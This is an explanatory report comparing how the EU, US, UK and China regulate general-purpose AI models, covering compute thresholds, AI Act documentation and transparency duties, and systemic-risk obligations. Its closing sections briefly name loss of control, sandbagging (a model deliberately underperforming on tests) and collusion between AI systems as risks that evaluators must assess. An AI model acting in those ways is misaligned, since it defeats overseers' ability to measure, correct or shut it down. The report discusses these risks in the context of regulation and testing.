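# Government regulation of AI models compared: the EU AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the UK and Chinese approaches

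## What the four governments are trying to regulate

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Since 2022 the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China have each set out what the developers of such models should test and disclose. The EU did so in a binding statute, the AI Act. The US federal government began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document published in October 2022. It has since relied on presidential orders and agreements with developers, while some states have passed their own laws. The UK leaves most questions about AI to its existing regulators and tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers. China requires companies to complete a security assessment before they open a generative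 AI service to the public.

Part of the difference between the four comes down to whether a rule attaches to a model or to the product around it.

### Models and systems

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition for today's neural networks in which a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are numbers adjusted during training, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs. Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, the chat service that OpenAI built around it, was a system. The European Commission considers that AI agents, which carry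 out tasks in several steps, are usually systems too, because they contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

Legal duties depend on this distinction between model and system, which can decide who is at fault. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level led the model to produce obscene replies. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that these remedies applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

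The AI Act began as a law about AI systems. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. A system's tier depended largely on its intended purpose, so software for immigration control or education would count as high-risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) identifies a problem with this approach, which is that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and therefore no obvious tier.

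A company that sells a hiring tool knows what the tool is for and can test it on job applications, but a company that releases a language model does not know whether its customers will use it to build a hiring tool, a tutor or a game. If the law puts every duty on the customer instead of the developer, it regulates a firm that never saw the training data and may be unable to retrain the model.

All of this was foreseeable in 2021. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) notes that GPT-3, a leading language model with no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The paper attributes the omission of such models to path dependence, since the Commission had kept the approach of a white paper from February 2020. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the legislative process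 was already at a late stage.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the repair left the Act with another gap. Providers of the most capable models carry heavy duties, while a system built on such a model carries little beyond transparency duties unless its use falls in a high-risk category. AlienChat lends this objection some support because the trouble there arose in the system. The Italian case suggests that regulating systems alone would not be enough either.

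China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public, but not to research and development that the public cannot access, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

### Content risk and capability risk

Content risk is the risk of harm from a model's output, such as illegal images, deepfakes, or speech that a state forbids. AlienChat is a clear example because the obscene text was itself the offence.

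Capability risk is the risk of harm from what a model can do or help someone do. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds complicated software vulnerabilities and works out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had found thousands by June. A description of a software flaw is inoffensive and useful to the company that wrote the software, but it is dangerous if an attacker reads it first.

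Content and capability require different tests. To test content, an examiner can send a model many prompts and count the answers that break a rule. Testing capability means setting a hard task, such as breaking into a practice network, and seeing whether the model manages it. A failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the examiner may not have drawn out everything it can do. The two categories also overlap. Instructions for making a nerve agent are text, which a filter can block, but they are dangerous because of what a reader could do with them.

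Governments have given the two different weight. Chinese regulators wrote the 2023 measures largely out of concern about unlawful or discriminatory content, misinformation and misuse of personal information. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 singles out models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and the term is broad enough to cover harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights.

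### Which instruments bind

A binding law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The AI Act is one, and so are the California and New York laws on frontier models (the most capable models of their time) that the law firm Pillsbury reports. China has no single AI statute. Its main rules are administrative measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, and are based on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

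Laws often leave details, such as how to embed a label in an image file, to technical standards. Chinese standards marked GB are mandatory. Those marked GB/T are only recommended, but regulators still refer to them when they judge whether a company has complied.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties behind it are compulsory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must show that it meets those duties by other adequate means. Model developers helped draft the code. Carey objects that this lets the companies that create the risks help decide what counts as a risk, but partly accepts the defence that few others have the technical knowledge.

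An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can place duties on companies only where a statute or the constitution already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of very large models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). His June 2026 order tells agencies to design a scheme for early government access to new models, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

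A developer that joins the scheme makes a voluntary commitment, as does one that lets the UK's AI Security Institute test a model before release. A company can usually withdraw from such a commitment without breaking any law.

Non-binding guidance varies considerably in weight. The Blueprint is non-binding, as are the five principles in the UK government's white paper of March 2023. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) lists these principles as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are also formally non-binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk that did not come with ignoring the Blueprint.

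### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers who want to put extra duties on the most capable models need some way of picking them out, preferably before release. The commonest choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The legal thresholds count a total.)

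The Commission treats training compute of 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and US rules have used a threshold of 10^26.

For many language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The approximation goes back to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6. When a model processes a token, each parameter accounts for about 2 operations. Training then runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

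Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens the result is:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

| Model | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | above, by a factor of 63 | below, at 63% of it | below, at about 6% of it |
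| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | above, by a factor of 1,200 | above, by a factor of 12 | above, by a factor of 1.2 |

The smaller model would cross 10^25 if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15. The larger one would drop below 10^26 with 16 trillion.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many newer models are "mixtures of experts" that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.1 × 10^25 operations if the total parameter count is used, well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but 1.3 × 10^24 if only active parameters are counted, well under it. The second figure is the better estimate because the threshold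 concerns operations performed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that compute depends on the active parameters.

Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The European Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the systemic-risk threshold, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but not compute used for safety testing or failed experiments.

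Compute has advantages as a legal test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. But compute measures the size of the effort to build a model, which is only loosely related to the model's danger. The same report notes that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

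Developers can also make models more capable without increasing their counted training compute. Training methods improve, so each year a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. A model can spend longer working on each answer, which doesn't add to its training compute. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats all of these as structural threats to compute thresholds, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

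A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. The exact numbers are uncertain because the forecast extrapolates from models released between 2017 and 2023, but it is hard to dispute that the count will rise while training runs keep growing. A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date would cover a steadier number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 new ones a year, but a developer could not know years ahead whether it would apply.

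Researchers disagree about whether these faults rule out compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour the thresholds if governments execute them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. The California report suggests using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine further, which seems the most defensible use. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and EU law allows a developer to argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission to designate a model below it. The US order of June 2026 replaces compute with a classified test of cyber capability. This measures the danger more directly, but it requires a model to test, so a developer cannot calculate the result in advance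 as it can with compute.

### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

Legal 500 covers the Chinese measures described below. Ropes & Gray covers US federal actions from January 2025 to March 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini covers the European deadlines of 2026.

- **March 2022:** China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- **October 2022:** The White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
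- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media take effect.
- **March 2023:** The UK government proposes five non-binding principles and no new regulator.
- **July 2023:** China issues its interim measures on generative AI services.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order with a 10^26 reporting threshold.
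- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **February 2025:** The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **July 2025:** The EU's code of practice and the Commission's Guidelines appear.
- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
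- **September 2025:** China's labelling rules for AI-generated content take effect.
- **September 2025:** California enacts its law on frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.
- **March 2026:** The White House sends Congress recommendations for AI legislation.
- **April 2026:** The CAC opens a nationwide enforcement campaign against unlawful AI applications.
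- **June 2026:** President Trump orders a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models.
- **July 2026:** China's rules on AI companions take effect.
- **August 2026:** The Commission gains power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **December 2026:** The EU's grace period for marking AI-generated content ends for systems already on the market before August.

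## What the EU requires of every general-purpose model

The top tier of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Below it are high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems that serve purposes listed in the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these purposes fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

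Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training data, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before sale. Limited-risk systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act leaves minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, largely unregulated.

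Because general-purpose models fit none of these tiers, legislators added a separate chapter for them late in the negotiations. Article 53 applies to every provider of such a model, and providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. According to the European Commission, the basic duties are needed because companies that build on these models have to understand them before they can meet their own duties under the Act.

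### Which models count, and who answers for them

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Developers cannot easily measure "significant generality", so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. If compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the threshold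 at about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the criterion covers language models far smaller than the leading ones.

The criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model, in which case the definition prevails. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because transcribing is all it does well. A music generator trained with the same compute meets the criterion if it can sing lyrics, because singing counts as speech, but it is also too narrow to be general-purpose. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

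The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Offering the model as a download, through a chatbot or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use it) counts as putting it on the market. Using the model internally also counts if that use is essential for providing a service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A provider outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

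Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and launches the app in the EU. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use there. If it has, the Canadian firm becomes the provider and has to document a model it did not train.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune existing models, training them further on additional data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider. The Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

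Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A legal software company now fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 billion tokens of court documents:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.7% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

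Companies that do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the legal threshold instead. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, otherwise. The legal software company's 4.2 × 10^22 exceeds the lower figure. So the same fine-tuning job leaves the company outside the rules if the original developer published its token count, but may bring it inside if the developer kept the count secret. This is odd, since the company does not control what the developer publishes. However, companies will often be able to make a rough estimate, and then this fallback does not apply.

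A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and says the test is mainly forward-looking.

### The four duties in Article 53

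Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators. It covers the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption, and how the provider tested the model, with the results. Providers must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. For a model without systemic risk, Article 53 requires the provider to record its tests but does not prescribe any.

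Article 53(1)(b) concerns companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The provider has to make this documentation available to them without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, it should cover:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable use policy
- the architecture, parameters, and formats of inputs and outputs
- instructions for integrating the model, and the infrastructure and tools this needs
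- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. To copy works for training, developers rely on that law's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights. A news site might do this in its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. The provider's policy must set out how it finds and respects these opt-outs. Article 53 does not require providers to send the policy to anyone, although the Commission encourages them to publish a summary.

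The fourth duty, in Article 53(1)(d), is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model. It is the only one of the duties that produces a public document. Providers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires more detail about some data sources than others.

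| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
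| Websites the provider scraped | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The summary covers every stage of training, but not documents that a model looks up while answering. Providers must also describe how they kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data, which is about the closest Article 53 comes to regulating harmful content.

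The template requires only rough quantities. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. Providers need not reveal the proportions of data from each source, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive.

The summary is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. A provider that later trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

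### Open models and older models

Providers of open-source models don't need to write documentation for regulators or downstream companies, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. The reasoning is that anyone can already inspect an open model. But publishing a model's parameters can reveal very little about its training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary are still required.

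To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence may require attribution, or that copies carry the same terms, but it can't otherwise restrict what people do with the model. The provider also may not make money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this rules out charging for commercial use, as well as collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless the collection is strictly for security. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption however open it is.

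All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect. If a provider can't reconstruct part of an older model's training data, it may leave that part out of the summary, with a justification. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, objects that the extra two years went to the models that dominated the market, including GPT-4 and the Claude and Gemini models of the time. Open Future also worried that developers would present new models as updates of old ones to prolong the delay.

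### What developers have disclosed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of openness among developers. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists thirteen companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

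Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, well down on the year before. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The paper notes that neither shares any information about its training data or its models' risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four such companies earned around five times as many points as the other nine on the part of the index that covers how companies build their models.

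These scores are better read as a measure of what companies disclose voluntarily, because they can't show whether the AI Act is working. Most of the models, such as Llama 4 and Grok 3, came out before August 2025, so their providers have until 2027 to comply. The index also measures public disclosure, while two of the four Article 53 duties produce documents that the public never sees.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, tested the summaries. They split the template into 242 checks, such as whether a summary gives the provider's name and, separately, its contact details. Each check earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and important checks counted for more. They combined the results into two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether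 readers can find and understand it).

By January 2026 they had found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus family of models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summary for Bria 3.2 scored 87% and 95%, the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 83% and 86%, and the one for the Polish model Bielik 88% and 71%. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. In response to a question about public training data, it stated that Microsoft complies with privacy law.

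A low score does not prove a breach, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as compulsory. Microsoft also had not labelled its document as a summary. More importantly, the researchers found no such document from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

Some of these companies had released new models by then. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both had published only very brief descriptions of the training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that developers were exploiting the Commission's inability to enforce the duty until 2 August 2026.

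Later counts support that explanation. In mid-2026, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted eleven models from seven providers with a summary on the official template. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the running tally in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the searchers used different methods and summaries are hard to find, but the prospect of enforcement seems to have prompted far more publication than the duty alone.

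The new summaries are mediocre. The lab, an Irish research group that includes two of the study's three authors, converts its scores into grades from A+ to F.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
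| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the top domains. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used, so outsiders could not work out which pages went into training. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

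These omissions matter more than the average grade because the list of domains is the part of the summary rights holders could most easily act on. The grades also partly reflect how hard the disclosure was. Bria, for example, trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls the list preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary, since a provider can use one for several models with the same training data. The AI Office has begun to press providers on this. It sent them its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

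### Objections from rights holders and developers

Rights holders wanted much more than the template gives them. The European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative organisations in criticising it in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025). A photographer can learn from a complete summary which large websites the developer scraped, but not whether the training data included her pictures. The AI Office won't check individual works for her, and the Law Society of Ireland notes in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that she would still have to prove in a national court that the developer used her work and infringed her rights.

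The Commission replies that the Act calls for a summary, which its recitals describe as comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". This is a convincing reading of the law. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, but this is weak help for the photographer because providers don't have to answer.

Developers have the opposite complaint, that details of their datasets are commercially sensitive. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under a similar California law as broad and general. The EU template already makes large concessions to this concern by using wide size bands and requiring very little detail about licensed data. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a crawler's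 name, since a crawler that obeys robots.txt must use a name that website owners can list.

The Law Society of Ireland also raises a more serious worry for developers, that a public list of sources could expose them to lawsuits in other countries. The template can't fully remove this risk, because one of the summary's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights.

The argument about disclosure is partly about who should benefit from training data. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) argues that easier access to data always leaves its owners somewhat worse off. Biga defends the EU's opt-out as a reasonable compromise if rights holders reserve their rights in a standard, machine-readable form, and adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces.

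That helps an author whose text a model reproduces, but not one whose work only helped to train it. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) therefore proposes a collective payment scheme tied to training. Open Future, which wrote the proposal for a Commission consultation on copyright, argues that individual licences mostly benefit the largest rights holders. Under a collective scheme, authors might depend less on summaries, because they would no longer need to show that a developer had used a particular work.

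### What the 2026 amending law changed

Many of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The legislators' reason was that the technical standards and the national oversight bodies were not ready.

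The delay will still matter after the rules apply, because high-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without complying. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amending law also narrows the high-risk category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The law moves machinery largely under its own sector's rules, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to them. A separate amendment bans systems that produce sexual deepfakes.

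The AI Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it will receive these providers' reports of serious incidents. ChatGPT therefore falls under the AI Office, while a hiring tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model stays under a national authority. National authorities also keep responsibility for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. For the largest developers, one regulator now oversees both the model and the product, which reduces the risk that a fault is missed because two authorities share responsibility.

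The amending law left the duties on general-purpose models almost unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that it neither suspends nor defers them. Two smaller changes affect model providers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers may also process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a model, though the new provision does not require them to look for bias.

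## What the EU requires of the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk must meet the Article 53 duties and four heavier ones in Article 55. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because it could harm the public. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

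High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the best models improve.

### How a model enters the category

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

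The second trigger usually comes first because developers plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the compute up front, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The model in the earlier example, with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 8% of the way through training, but its developer could have calculated this before the run began.

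A provider can use its notification to argue that the model is an exception, for example because its capabilities fall well short of those of the leading models. The European Commission says the extra duties end when it tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer therefore risks breaching them.

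Rebuttals will probably become more common. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises while the threshold stays the same, so a model slightly above the threshold can be far behind the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the version of the Act in force from July 2026 still had the original threshold. If the number of models above it grows as fast as Kumar and Manning forecast, the Commission will have to either raise it or process a lot of paperwork.

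The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This lets it cover capable distilled models. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Another criterion is impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

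### The four duties in Article 55

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing the model, releasing it or using it
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay"
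- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The second duty covers development as well as release, so a provider cannot wait until release to address a model's risks. But the article does not specify which risks to test for, how much risk is too much, or how many days count as "undue delay". The Code of Practice exists largely to fill these gaps.

### The safety framework

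The code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, concern the Article 53 duties. The third, drafted by independent experts rather than Commission officials, sets out how to comply with Article 55. This chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the Commission's March 2025 draft.

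A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess risks, when it will consider them acceptable, and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it.

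The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Because notification usually comes early, a company should have its limits in writing before it sees the final test results. It can change them later, but must record how and why. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and of every update within five business days. At least once a year after release, the company must review the framework and any failures to follow it.

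During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after using a certain amount of compute. It must complete a full assessment before release.

The framework must also state who is responsible for what. For example, a head of research may own the risks, but the executive who monitors them should not also run research or product development. This exact division is optional, but a company that adopts it is presumed to have met the requirement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats the allocation of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarifying, and provides a detailed checklist.

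### Which risks a company must assess

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including the risk that a model makes weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure
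- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list many examples, including risks to privacy, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from child sexual abuse material and from illegal, hateful or false content. The company has to consider these risks but can conclude that its model does not pose them at a systemic level.

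The chapter is therefore mainly about capability risk. Of the four compulsory risks, only manipulation is close to content risk, and it covers a model's power to persuade people at scale, not a single false or offensive answer.

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how harm might come about and lists characteristics of the model that could contribute. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the possible characteristics in the chapter include adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, which matter particularly for agents.

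### How the company tests the model

Tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The chapter covers *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, in detail. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. As a guide, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

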